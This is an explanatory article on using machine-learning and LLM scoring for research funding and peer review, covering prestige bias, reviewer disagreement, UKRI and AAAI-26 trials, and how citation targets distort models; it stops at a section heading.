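# Bias and interpretability when machine-learning systems score research papers for funding and editorial decisions

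## What the scoring systems are and where they are used

Research funders, journals and conferences select work mostly by peer review, in which other researchers in the field read the work, comment on it and usually give it a mark. Because reviewers' time is scarce and reviewers often disagree, some of these organisations have begun to test or use machine learning, which relies on programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. A score is the number or class that such a program gives a paper or proposal and that people then use in a decision.

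The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national research evaluation, uses expert scores to help set universities' funding. In the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts spent a year scoring 185,594 outputs, such as journal articles, from one to four stars, with four meaning "world-leading". A formula combines the stars with marks for the rest of a university's submission, and the result sets the block grant the university gets each year for the next seven years. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook for research funders, describes how the UK funding bodies paid the University of Wolverhampton to test whether machine learning could support or partly replace those experts. It did not replace them in 2021, but in such a scheme a model would predict an article's stars from the article and some facts about it, and the formula would use that prediction.

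### Three kinds of system

Most of these models are trained on a collection of past examples, called training data. Each example has an input, the information the model gets about a paper (text, references, authors, institution, journal), and a target, which the developer wants the model to predict.

Citation models predict how often other papers will cite a given paper, for example within five years. The developer takes papers old enough to have that count, gives the model information that was available about each one on the day it appeared, and adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the real counts. For a new paper, the model then outputs an expected number of citations or a probability that the paper will be among the most cited in its field. Nobody has to rate the papers, so the training data takes little work to collect, but the model is trained to predict other researchers'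 attention, which reflects quality only indirectly. Developers can train similar models on proposals by using a project's later results instead of citations. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, mention an analysis by Sikimić and Radovanović (2022) in which traditional machine learning predicted a range of outcomes well for projects proposed at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory.

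Other models are trained on old submissions and the marks or decisions people gave them, so they learn what one particular funder's reviewers tended to like. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, has used such a system since 2023 in its biomedical calls, which draw more than 600 proposals for 25 to 33 grants. As Newman-Griffis and colleagues describe it, the foundation feeds in the full scientific text of each proposal, without personal data or information on the team's research background. Three algorithms, trained on earlier years' proposals and scores and retrained every year, each estimate the probability that the proposal will not win funding. When the algorithms flag a proposal as weak, two human reviewers look at it, and the foundation rejects it only if both are fairly sure that it is not good enough.

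Large language models (LLMs), such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, can review research without any past marks. They have learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. The user supplies a paper or proposal and a prompt (instructions in plain words), and the model writes a review, usually with a rating. Any standard its ratings reflect comes from the training text and the prompt, since nobody set "good research" as the model's target.

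Thelwall and colleagues tried this on 2,267 applications to two British research councils, the ESRC (social science) and the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences), from four open calls in 2023. Their prompts set out the councils' assessment criteria and told the model to act as an expert reviewer. They gave the model two sections of each application, the vision and the approach. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes both councils, kept the applications on a system cut off from the internet, so the team could only use small and medium-sized open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. For most models, the team scored each application by averaging ten ratings, each from a slightly different wording of the instructions.

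These kinds of system overlap. For example, if a funder fine-tunes an LLM on its reviewers' past scores, the result is both an LLM and a system trained to imitate reviewers.

### Proxies, error and bias

These systems rely on proxies for scientific value, such as citations or reviewers' marks, because nobody has a measurement of scientific value itself to train them on. Ben Steyn co-heads the UK Metascience Unit, a government and UKRI team that studies how science is funded and run. He says that citations have many known problems as a proxy for quality and that peer review is subjective, slow and expensive, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026). The four UKRI calls show how subjective peer review is. Thelwall and colleagues compared how different reviewers ranked the same proposals and found an average agreement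 of 0.24, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Some of that disagreement is random error, which scatters scores in no particular direction. One reviewer may be tired and another generous, and an LLM may answer 4 on one run and 5 on the next. Averaging over more reviewers or more runs shrinks this error, which is why the team collected ten ratings. Bias pushes the scores of some kind of work the same way every time, so averaging does not reduce it. In the second ESRC call, the reviewers' mean mark was 4.09 out of 6, while Google's Gemma 3 27B, the best of the six models, averaged 4.86 over its ten prompts. This bias does little harm if a funder only wants a ranking, since a shift that everyone shares does not change the order. The order does change when a bias raises only some applicants' scores, as with prestige bias, where the same work gets a better score because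 its author, institution or journal has high standing.

Blinding has long been a partial defence against this bias in human review. In single-blind review, the reviewers know who the authors are but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. With a model, blinding is a choice about what information to include in the input. "la Caixa" leaves out personal data and the team's background, which brings its system fairly close to double-blind review.

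The two main concerns about these systems are inherited bias and scores that nobody can explain. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that AI-based assessment may replicate past inequities, such as gender disparities or better outcomes for specific institutions. If past reviewers overrated work by famous names, a model that does the same will predict their scores more accurately, so ordinary training reinforces the bias. The scores are hard to explain because a language model consists of millions or billions of numbers that a reader cannot interpret. An LLM reviewer can write reasons for its rating, but these are also generated text and may not reflect how it produced the rating. According to the handbook, "la Caixa", whose system was already live, wanted more insight into how the algorithms identify weak proposals and had approved an internal project to study it. The lack of explanation makes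 the problem of bias worse, because people cannot tell a biased score from a sound one.

### Published papers, manuscripts and proposals

A published paper has finished results, a named journal and, after a while, citations. Funders score such papers to decide whom to fund, as in the REF. A manuscript under review has results but no journal or citations. A proposal has at most preliminary results. According to Thelwall and colleagues, scoring one therefore partly means estimating how likely it is to succeed and how valuable that success would be. The applicants also legitimately matter more for a proposal, since their ability to deliver the work is one of UKRI's criteria. Hiding their names therefore deprives a funder of relevant information that an editor can do without.

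An LLM's training data may well include a published article and praise for it, but should not include a confidential proposal. An LLM that ranks published papers well might be doing so partly by using information about their reception from its training data. If so, it would do worse on proposals.

For these reasons, it is risky to apply a finding about one kind of document to another. The Wolverhampton experiment concerns published articles. Thelwall also leads a project, listed in UKRI's *Metascience Research Grants Successful Projects* (2025), that tests LLMs on scoring papers for the REF and reviewing manuscripts for journals. The AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference concern manuscripts. The "la Caixa" system and the 2,267 UKRI applications concern proposals, which have been studied less because funders usually keep rejected applications and their marks confidential.

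### Who uses them and who forbids them

Conferences and journals have mostly used machine output alongside human review. AAAI-26, a large AI conference held in January 2026, added an AI-written review without a rating to the human reviews in its first round. Publishers also run software before review, mainly to catch plagiarism, manipulated images and breaches of journal policy rather than to score merit. They are much stricter about outside reviewers' use of AI. Hoch (2025), in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*, notes that *Science* bars reviewers from using generative AI, while PLOS and Wiley let them use it for tasks such as translating or editing their own comments. Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, defends the double standard on grounds of confidentiality, since a journal can run its own tools in a controlled environment that keeps unpublished work out of someone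 else's training data.

Funders set similar limits. Since 28 April 2026, the Australian Research Council has let assessors use AI only for the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of their drafts, according to its announcement. In the UK, UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, the policy in force in July 2026, allows assessors to polish their language with AI but not to enter any part of an application. A group of British funders that includes UKRI, Wellcome and Cancer Research UK revisited the subject in June 2026. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, they repeat the ban for reviewers and add that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. However, they reserve the right to "process" applications with their own secure tools, a broad term that could cover many uses.

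In a British case from the same summer, CRANE, an EPSRC-funded cybersecurity research network, opened a call in June for pilot projects worth about £580,000 in all. In the call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in the "initial assessment", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that an award panel would make the final ranking decisions. On 25 September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the proposals before any person read them. Academics protested, and by 5 October CRANE had promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE had arguably given notice that it might use AI, but an applicant rejected at the initial assessment never reaches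 the panel, so the AI tool's decision is the final one for that applicant.

UKRI itself is moving more slowly, though under real pressure. Applications to it rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, reports that the intense competition has been put down partly to AI, which makes applications easier to write, and partly to tighter finances. UKRI wants to cut processing times by at least half by 2031, and in September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures to start from October:

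- limits on applications to calls where it expects very many
- larger and longer awards for strategic government priorities
- more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess a call
- interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards
- more distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals
- a first sift by UKRI staff, who may reject applications themselves
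- a trial of weighted criteria that balance excellence against a call's strategic aims
- AI-assisted assessment, starting with a retrospective trial

Only the last of these involves a machine score, and for now it cannot cause anyone to lose a grant. UKRI and the Metascience Unit will run AI on past applications and compare its results with the decisions that people made. A weakness of this design is that it treats the old decisions as the standard, so an AI that reproduced any prestige bias in them would appear to perform well. No results seem to be public as of early December 2026. Research Agenda quotes Steyn as saying that the unit's own work on AI-driven indicators of research quality is "not a commitment to deploy them".

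UKRI has also paid for outside trials. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes one, led by Francesco Osborne at the Open University with a grant of about £200,000. It was to test LLMs at sifting out weak proposals, serving as a third reviewer, summarising the other reviews, and scoring single criteria such as originality. The team aimed to deliver a blueprint for funders by October 2026, which does not seem to be out either. But the September paper by Thelwall and colleagues, which Osborne co-wrote, does give results. Gemma's averaged scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. The correlation with single reviewers was 0.19, a little below the 0.24 between reviewers. With single members of the final funding panels it was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

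Someone who used Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would agree with the reviewers 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model saw only part of each application, so the real figure may be higher. The trial also used medium-sized models, which are much weaker than the strongest now available. The team thinks such scores might help to find the weakest proposals or stand in for one reviewer among several, but are too weak to replace experts at the panel stage.

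## Deciding whether to use a machine score

Gemma's scores agreed only weakly with the reviewers' marks in the UKRI trial, but the reviewers agreed only weakly with one another too. A funder or editor considering a model should therefore compare it with the human process it would join or replace. The result depends on the task. A model may well be better than people at finding a mistake in a proof and worse at deciding which of two sound papers matters more.

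People who want AI in peer review usually argue first from workload. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, a discussion paper in *Management Science*, treats peer review as an operations system that comes under stress when submissions exceed its capacity, as is happening now that AI tools help authors produce research faster. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 initial submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. According to Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, it needed a committee of over 28,000 people, nearly three times the size of the previous one. A committee that grows so fast has to take in less experienced reviewers. Supporters also point out that human review was never very good. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list low agreement among reviewers, missed errors,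 bias for or against certain authors and methods, and resistance to unorthodox findings.

They also list worries about AI: invented sources, leniency, a failure to reward novelty, biases learned from human text, manipulation by authors, and unclear responsibility for mistakes. In *AI peer review needs to be peer-reviewed*, Jacobson argues that journals should hold off on AI review until someone has shown that it meets the standards authors and editors expect.

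Another objection holds even if a model makes no more mistakes than a human reviewer. An author whose paper is rejected can send it elsewhere and get different reviewers, who often disagree with the first ones. If many journals used the same model, it would repeat its mistake about a paper at each one. King and Worthington discuss a related risk, that wide use of AI could narrow research perspectives and concentrate influence in a few providers, but EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that they did not measure it.

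### How much human reviewers disagree

The best evidence on disagreement comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In 2021 its programme chairs picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees that did not know about the duplication. The two committees made opposite recommendations on 203 (23%) of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*).

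That figure makes the committees look more consistent than they were. Each accepted only about 22.7% of the papers, so even two committees choosing at random would agree on most papers by rejecting them. Random committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of the papers, and the real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that.

The committees disagreed more often about accepted papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 77.3% expected if both had chosen at random. Their agreement on the top papers was barely better than chance. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

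Some of this disagreement is harmless. When the chairs later asked senior committee members about the papers on which the committees had split, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. Allowing for papers that a committee had marked as close calls lowers the disagreement from 23% to 16%. In other cases, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The experiment's results may also be slightly off because some authors put most of their effort into defending the copy with the better scores. Still, they are close to those of a smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014, in which the committees split on 43 of 166 papers (Cortes and Lawrence, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

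Applying one standard to every paper does little to show that a model is fairer, because a program that ranked papers by length would also apply one standard. There may not be a single correct ranking for a model to find, since co-authors who ranked their joint papers at NeurIPS 2021 disagreed about a third of the time.

### How far a famous name sways reviewers

There are fewer good experiments on prestige bias in human review, because journals rarely let anyone submit the same paper twice. The organisers of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, instead gave each paper four reviewers, two who saw the authors' names and affiliations and two who did not. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) found that the reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors (an estimated odds multiplier of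 1.63), top universities (1.58) and top companies (2.10). If a paper has a 25% chance of a positive recommendation (odds of one to three), a multiplier of 1.63 raises the chance to about 35%, and one of 2.10 raises it to about 41%. The multiplier for female authors was 0.78, which was not statistically significant in this trial alone but was in a meta-analysis with other experiments.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested a more extreme contrast between authors. The team submitted a finance journal a paper written jointly by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*. The team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and 821 agreed. When the invitation named only Smith, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% when it named neither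 author and 28.5% when it named only Inoua.

This already shows that a famous author gets reviewers more easily, but it makes the reviews hard to compare, since people who agree to review a laureate may differ from people who agree to review a novice. So the team took the people who had accepted an invitation that named no author and randomly assigned each of them an anonymous version of the paper, one with Smith's name, or one with Inoua's. Rejection was recommended by 48% of those who saw the anonymous version, 23% of those who saw Smith's name, and 65% of those who saw Inoua's. The study used only one paper, and the two men differed in fame about as much as any two authors could, so the effect is probably much smaller for most pairs of authors.

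Other results are more mixed. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covers 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and reports that newcomers to a conference are under-represented where reviewers see the names. This is only a correlation, since conferences that hide names may differ in other ways. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes research in which hiding names reduced bias less than hoped. Researchers from the lowest-ranked third of groups gained nothing, and reviewers disagreed more about the same paper. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, a study of how reviewers judge abstracts, also gives less support to the idea that reviewers simply follow status. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* attributes such conflicts partly to differences in data and method,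 and partly to most studies covering only one journal or conference.

Reviewers who can see names probably favour famous ones, by an amount that varies a lot. But a journal can easily hide names from its human reviewers, so a model that does not see names should be compared with human reviewers who do not see them either. This makes the bias a weaker argument for AI than it seems. The argument is somewhat stronger for proposals, because funders have a legitimate reason to show reviewers who the applicants are. However, a model that sees the same information may have learned the same preference, and a funder has to test for that separately.

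### How good AI reviews are

King and Worthington, both at Harvard, compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. They used every eligible paper sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. The sample had 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, since ten manuscripts had two. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated their review as high or very high quality.

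Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript in two ways, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then compared each AI review with the human one, with their sources hidden. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same review won both times. With the purpose-written prompt, the AI review won 132 of the 134 comparisons, and the order of presentation changed the result in the other two. Three former journal editors, also blind to the source, judged ten pairs each and preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 cases. Across the overall comparisons and the separate areas, such as methods or framing, the AI review won in 87% to 100% of pairs.

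*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether the AI judge favoured AI prose. In the main comparison, the judge saw only the two reviews, so it could have favoured a fluent review that misdescribed the paper. When it also got the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026). The researchers also checked individual claims against the manuscripts. They counted 57 errors in 1,039 assessments of claims from the AI reviews without tools (5.5%) and 152 in 956 for the human reviews (15.9%).

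*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) lists several criticisms. Almost all the papers were quantitative, an LLM wrote the criteria for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The editors also had not read the manuscripts. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, which the researchers disclosed as a conflict of interest, although the result reflects badly on the service's own reviewers. These problems don't seem enough to explain such a large lead, but they limit how far the result applies beyond quantitative social science.

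The larger limit is that the comparison measured how useful the reviews were, and neither side had to accept or reject papers. This is because rapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author revise, and not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular journal's standard. The service also removes the authors' names before review, so the study cannot show whether Claude would have favored a Harvard professor over an unknown one.

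King and Worthington mention two other comparisons from 2026, which had opposite results. At *BMJ Open*, the human reports on 119 articles were more detailed than ChatGPT's and covered a wider range of points. At a cardiology journal, two editors compared reviews of 40 manuscripts and preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria. In a project at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) that compared whole reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, which is a demanding test because editors don't usually get the best reviewer.

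### The AAAI-26 trial

AAAI-26 tried AI reviews on all 22,977 papers that entered full review. The system finished in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper. It checked each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to test the mathematics and search the web for earlier work, and it then criticised and revised its draft review. AAAI ruled out numerical ratings, automatic decisions and any replacement of human reviewers.

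Biswas and colleagues, who built the system, then surveyed authors and committee members. They got 5,834 responses, each about one human or AI review. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three criteria, respondents found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors and give unhelpful suggestions. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did. Taking part was voluntary and the AI reviews were labelled as such, so enthusiasm or hostility towards AI may have affected the ratings.

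The answers about what the reviews missed are perhaps more useful to a funder. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed that it overlooked points a human would probably have caught. In the written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

A separate test supports this. The team used an LLM to plant errors in published papers, making 783 altered versions, and checked whether the system's reviews identified the errors. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those concerning significance. A single plain prompt caught 61% and 26%, so results depend heavily on how an organisation sets up the model. A funder cannot assume that pasting proposals into a chatbot will match AAAI's results.

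### From a useful review to a decision

A reviewer can list a paper's faults accurately without knowing whether it belongs in the top quarter. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment that tested whether AI models can make that judgement. Verma and colleagues had six OpenAI models review 137 anonymised manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, using the association's own guidelines. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than 25%.

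Verma links this to training models on human preferences, which seems to favour tolerance and kindness over the severity that peer review sometimes needs. That may be right, but a simpler problem is that the researchers did not give the models a target acceptance rate, and a model that reads one manuscript at a time has no information about how many places there are. If its ratings rank the papers sensibly, a conference could ignore its verdicts and take the top quarter. The conference cannot tell from the number of acceptances alone whether the ranking is sensible.

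Leniency varies among newer models too, so an organisation has to measure it again whenever it changes models. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 LLMs with human reviewers on 898 papers from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Most of the models rated the papers too generously. The worst case they highlight is Llama-3.3-70B, whose average ratings were 1.50 to 2.43 points above the human ones on a ten-point scale. But GPT-5.4 was about half a point stricter than the humans on both sets of ICLR papers.

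Li and colleagues also found that LLMs overrate weaker papers especially, which would be a serious fault in a tool for screening out weak proposals. However, some of this would happen with any second reviewer. A paper with very low scores often got them partly through bad luck with its reviewers, so new reviewers will tend to rate it higher. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average final scores was 0.586. If the two sets of scores are about equally spread, a paper two points below average with one committee would, on average, be only about 1.2 points below average with the other. Testing whether a model is too lenient on weak work would require comparing it with a second human panel on the same papers.

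### Three uses and the evidence each needs

Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, distinguishes between administrative (checking documents), analytical (informing a reviewer) and evaluative (deciding an outcome) uses of AI in funding.

Checking documents means finding missing forms, wrong dates or costs that do not add up. Staff can verify the results, so a funder needs little more than a count of the model's errors and the time it saves. Technopolis Group cites a Portuguese scheme for energy-efficiency reimbursements in which AI raised reviewers' productivity by about 20% and produced almost no false alarms. The evidence for this use is fairly good, although an applicant can still lose a grant if nobody checks a false alarm.

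When a model informs a reviewer, the organisation needs to know whether the final decisions get better, not just whether people like the reviews. At AAAI-26, 13.8% of the committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, but nobody knows whether those changes were improvements. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimates that at least 15.8% of the reviews at ICLR 2024 were written with an LLM's help. It compared pairs of papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one of the two had received an AI-assisted review. That paper was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted on average, and 4.9 points more likely if it was borderline. The paired papers may have differed in other ways, and software had to guess which reviews were AI-assisted. Even so, the AI seems to have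 changed some decisions, although people made all of them.

A better design would assign AI help at random and have a separate panel judge the decisions without knowing who had help. NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment* partly follows this design. Consenting reviewers work with an LLM under different conditions, and the organisers log what the reviewers ask the LLM and compare the reviews.

Using a machine score to decide an outcome requires more evidence than any other use, but the least evidence is available for it. A funder would have to show that the model ranks proposals at least as well as the panel it replaces, on the same kind of document and for the same call. It would also need to know how often the model screens out proposals that would have succeeded after a full assessment, which it can only learn by fully assessing some of the proposals the model would reject. It would need to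 know, too, whether the errors fall more heavily on some applicants. One way to check is a swap test, which scores the same work again with only the author's name, institution or record changed. The studies of review quality provide none of this evidence. Turner, who is impressed by King and Worthington's results, also reads them as evidence about improving papers and would leave the decision to publish to an accountable editor.

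Technopolis Group would limit or prohibit scoring, ranking and exclusion by AI in public innovation funding for now. It accepts AI for sorting proposals but wants a person to review the result if the sorting can exclude someone. CRANE's first sift did not meet this standard, but the "la Caixa" system does, because people check every proposal it flags.

### Lotteries, fellow applicants and staff

Instead of using a model, a funder with too many proposals could check which ones are sound and then draw the winners at random from those. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, recommend considering this for schemes in which reviewers can no longer tell the top proposals apart. Their example is the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, where only about 5% of proposals now fall below the quality threshold of 70%, down from about 20% in earlier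 years. The change coincided with the spread of LLMs, which help applicants write a polished proposal however good or bad the underlying idea is.

The NeurIPS experiment gives some support to using a lottery among the very best papers. The committees' choices among those papers were only 8% more consistent than random ones, so a lottery would lose little of the information reviewers agree on. Across all submissions the figure was 35%, which is a good reason not to draw lots among everyone. The draw itself also has no prestige bias, and applicants can understand it without having a model explained to them.

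The hard part of running a lottery is deciding who enters the draw. If 95% of proposals pass the threshold, the draw includes nearly every applicant. A funder could raise the threshold, but then reviewers would again have to make fine distinctions between good proposals, and any bias they have would affect who gets in. Lotteries therefore work best where reviewers can reliably recognise unsound work and struggle only to rank the rest.

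UKRI's plan to have more applicants review one another addresses the shortage of reviewers, since every new proposal brings a new reviewer. Averaging more marks per proposal also reduces random error. But reviewers competing for the same money have a reason to mark rivals down, and they are about as likely as anyone else to be impressed by a famous name. The method needs safeguards against tactical marking more than new technology.

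Staff triage, which UKRI is also introducing, is quick, and an applicant can ask a named person for the reasons. It suits questions such as whether a proposal is eligible or fits the call. It is less suited to judging scientific merit, because programme staff usually know less about the topic than a specialist reviewer. A proposal they wrongly reject is also lost, as it would be if a model had rejected it.

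A funder could compare these options on one past call before committing to any. It would give a sample of the old proposals to a new expert panel, without the applicants' names or the original results, and count how many of the panel's favourites each method would have kept. UKRI's retrospective trial compares AI only with the decisions people made at the time. Adding a random draw among the eligible proposals would take almost no extra work and would show how much the model and the original reviewers had improved on chance.

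## Choosing what the model is trained to predict

An organisation that trains its own model has to choose a target for it to predict, and high accuracy cannot make up for a bad choice. If the target favours papers from certain journals or countries, a model that predicts it perfectly will favour them just as much. As with UKRI's retrospective trial, an accuracy test against the same target will not reveal this bias.

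Later citations and past reviewers' scores both reflect factors other than the quality of the work, and researchers have measured the influence of these factors in more detail for citations.

### Merit and attention

A simple way to think about a paper's citations is as a product:

citations = merit × journal attention × author attention × country attention × luck

Merit here means the number of citations a paper would typically attract if it were published in an average journal by an author of average prominence. An attention factor of 2 means that the journal, author or country doubles that number. This measure is still narrow, since a paper that changes how nurses treat patients may attract few citations from other researchers.

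Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so log citations equal log merit plus the logs of the attention factors and of luck. Developers often train a model to minimize its squared errors. The best prediction by that standard is the average log citations of all papers with the same inputs, which equals their average log merit plus their average log attention. Luck averages out because it is unrelated to the inputs, but attention averages out only if the inputs contain no information about it. If they do, ignoring that information would make the errors larger, so training leads the model to use it. More training data makes the model's estimate of the attention part more precise but doesn't remove it from the prediction.

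### Two journals with equally good papers

Suppose journals A and B each publish 1,000 equally good papers. Citations in each journal follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 1. Journal A has more readers, so each of its papers gets twice the citations it would have got in B. A developer labels the 100 most cited of the 2,000 papers, the top 5%, as "high impact".

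Put B's median paper at 0 on the log scale. A's median paper is then at ln 2 = 0.693. The cut-off t has to leave 100 papers above it:

1,000 × P(Z > t − 0.693) + 1,000 × P(Z > t) = 100

Z is a standard normal variable, and the solution is t ≈ 2.088. Journal A's papers pass if they are more than 2.088 − 0.693 = 1.395 standard deviations above their own median, and about 82 do. Journal B's papers must be more than 2.088 standard deviations above theirs, and about 18 are. Journal A therefore gets about 82% of the labels, although its papers are no better than B's.

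The imbalance is this large because the label marks only papers at the top end of the citation distribution. If the developer compared one random paper from each journal, the paper from A would have more citations 69% of the time. If the label marked only the top 1%, A's share would rise to about 87%.

If merit explains all the differences within each journal, the 50 best papers in each deserve the label. In B, 32 of those 50 don't get the label, and 32 weaker papers in A get it instead. A model that predicted every label correctly would be wrong about merit for 32 of the 100 papers it picked.

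Suppose instead that A has no extra readers but its papers have twice the merit. The citation counts would be the same, but the labels would be right. The counts alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart, so researchers have looked for ways to compare the same work under different levels of attention.

### How much journals add

Sometimes the same article appears in two journals. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, found 4,532 pairs of papers with the same title, first author and number of references, in journals with different impact factors (a journal's average citations per recent paper). The copies in the higher-impact journals averaged 11.9 citations and those in the lower-impact journals 6.33, so the doubling in the example above is realistic. A clear gap remained after the researchers adjusted for field and year. Mathematics was an exception,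 with averages of 5.00 and 5.05.

The copy in the higher-impact journal had more citations in 43.6% of the pairs and fewer in 22.2%. The rest were ties, mostly because nobody had cited either copy. Duplicates are also unusual papers. *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009), by the same researchers, reports that duplicates make up about one in 2,000 papers and generally appear in journals with below-average impact factors. Someone who knows both copies may also prefer to cite the one in the more prestigious journal, which would widen the citation gap even if that copy had no extra readers.

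Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*, used preprints instead of duplicates. Preprints are drafts that researchers post publicly before a journal publishes them. A journal cannot affect the citations a preprint gets before publication, so these give an estimate of the paper's own citation rate, φ. After publication the rate becomes φθ, where θ is the journal's multiplier. Because early citations bring later ones, the expected long-run total is about m(e^(φθ) − 1), where m is a constant that affects how fast citations start to accumulate.

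Traag fitted this model to preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics. For condensed-matter physics papers from 2016, *Nature*'s multiplier was between 6.0 and 9.9. By a rough estimate, a paper with about 200 citations in *Nature* would have received fewer than ten had it stayed a preprint, though the gap between two journals would be smaller. Across fields and years, high-impact journals tended to choose papers with higher citation rates of their own (an average correlation of 0.54) and to have larger multipliers (0.45). So both explanations for journal A are partly true of real journals. Even φ doesn't reflect merit alone, since a famous author's preprint may attract citations before any journal accepts it.

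### How much a famous author adds

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that well-known scientists get more credit for a given contribution than unknown ones. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about the rich getting richer. The effect is hard to test because famous scientists may do better work.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied American life scientists who became investigators of the prestigious Howard Hughes Medical Institute. They counted citations only to papers from before the appointment, because the appointment could not have changed their content. They matched 3,636 of these papers with papers by winners of early-career prizes. Paired papers had the same journal and year, about the same number of authors and nearly the same number of citations up to the appointment. If reputation matters, the new investigator's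 paper should gain more citations than its match after the appointment.

Overall, the appointment hardly increased citations to a scientist's earlier papers. The clearest gain was for papers from the year just before the appointment, which received 24 extra citations over the next ten years; the matched papers averaged 68. The gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals, and was also larger for papers on newer topics and for scientists who had been less eminent. Readers apparently rely on an author's reputation most when they have little other information about a paper.

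This is a good reason not to assume that fame explains most of famous scientists' citations. However, the experiment compared already successful scientists who rose further in status with other prizewinners. Matching them on earlier citations also removed any advantage their names had already brought. The gap between a famous author and an unknown one could be much larger.

Using later funding as the target has a similar problem. Across 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America, 26% of applicants who won an early-career grant went on to win a later one, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants close to the cut-off, who should be about equally good, the figures were 20% and 18%. The remaining difference seems to come mainly from winners applying again more often, not from reviewers marking them higher. A model trained to predict who wins later grants would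 partly learn to predict who had been encouraged to keep applying.

### Country and gender

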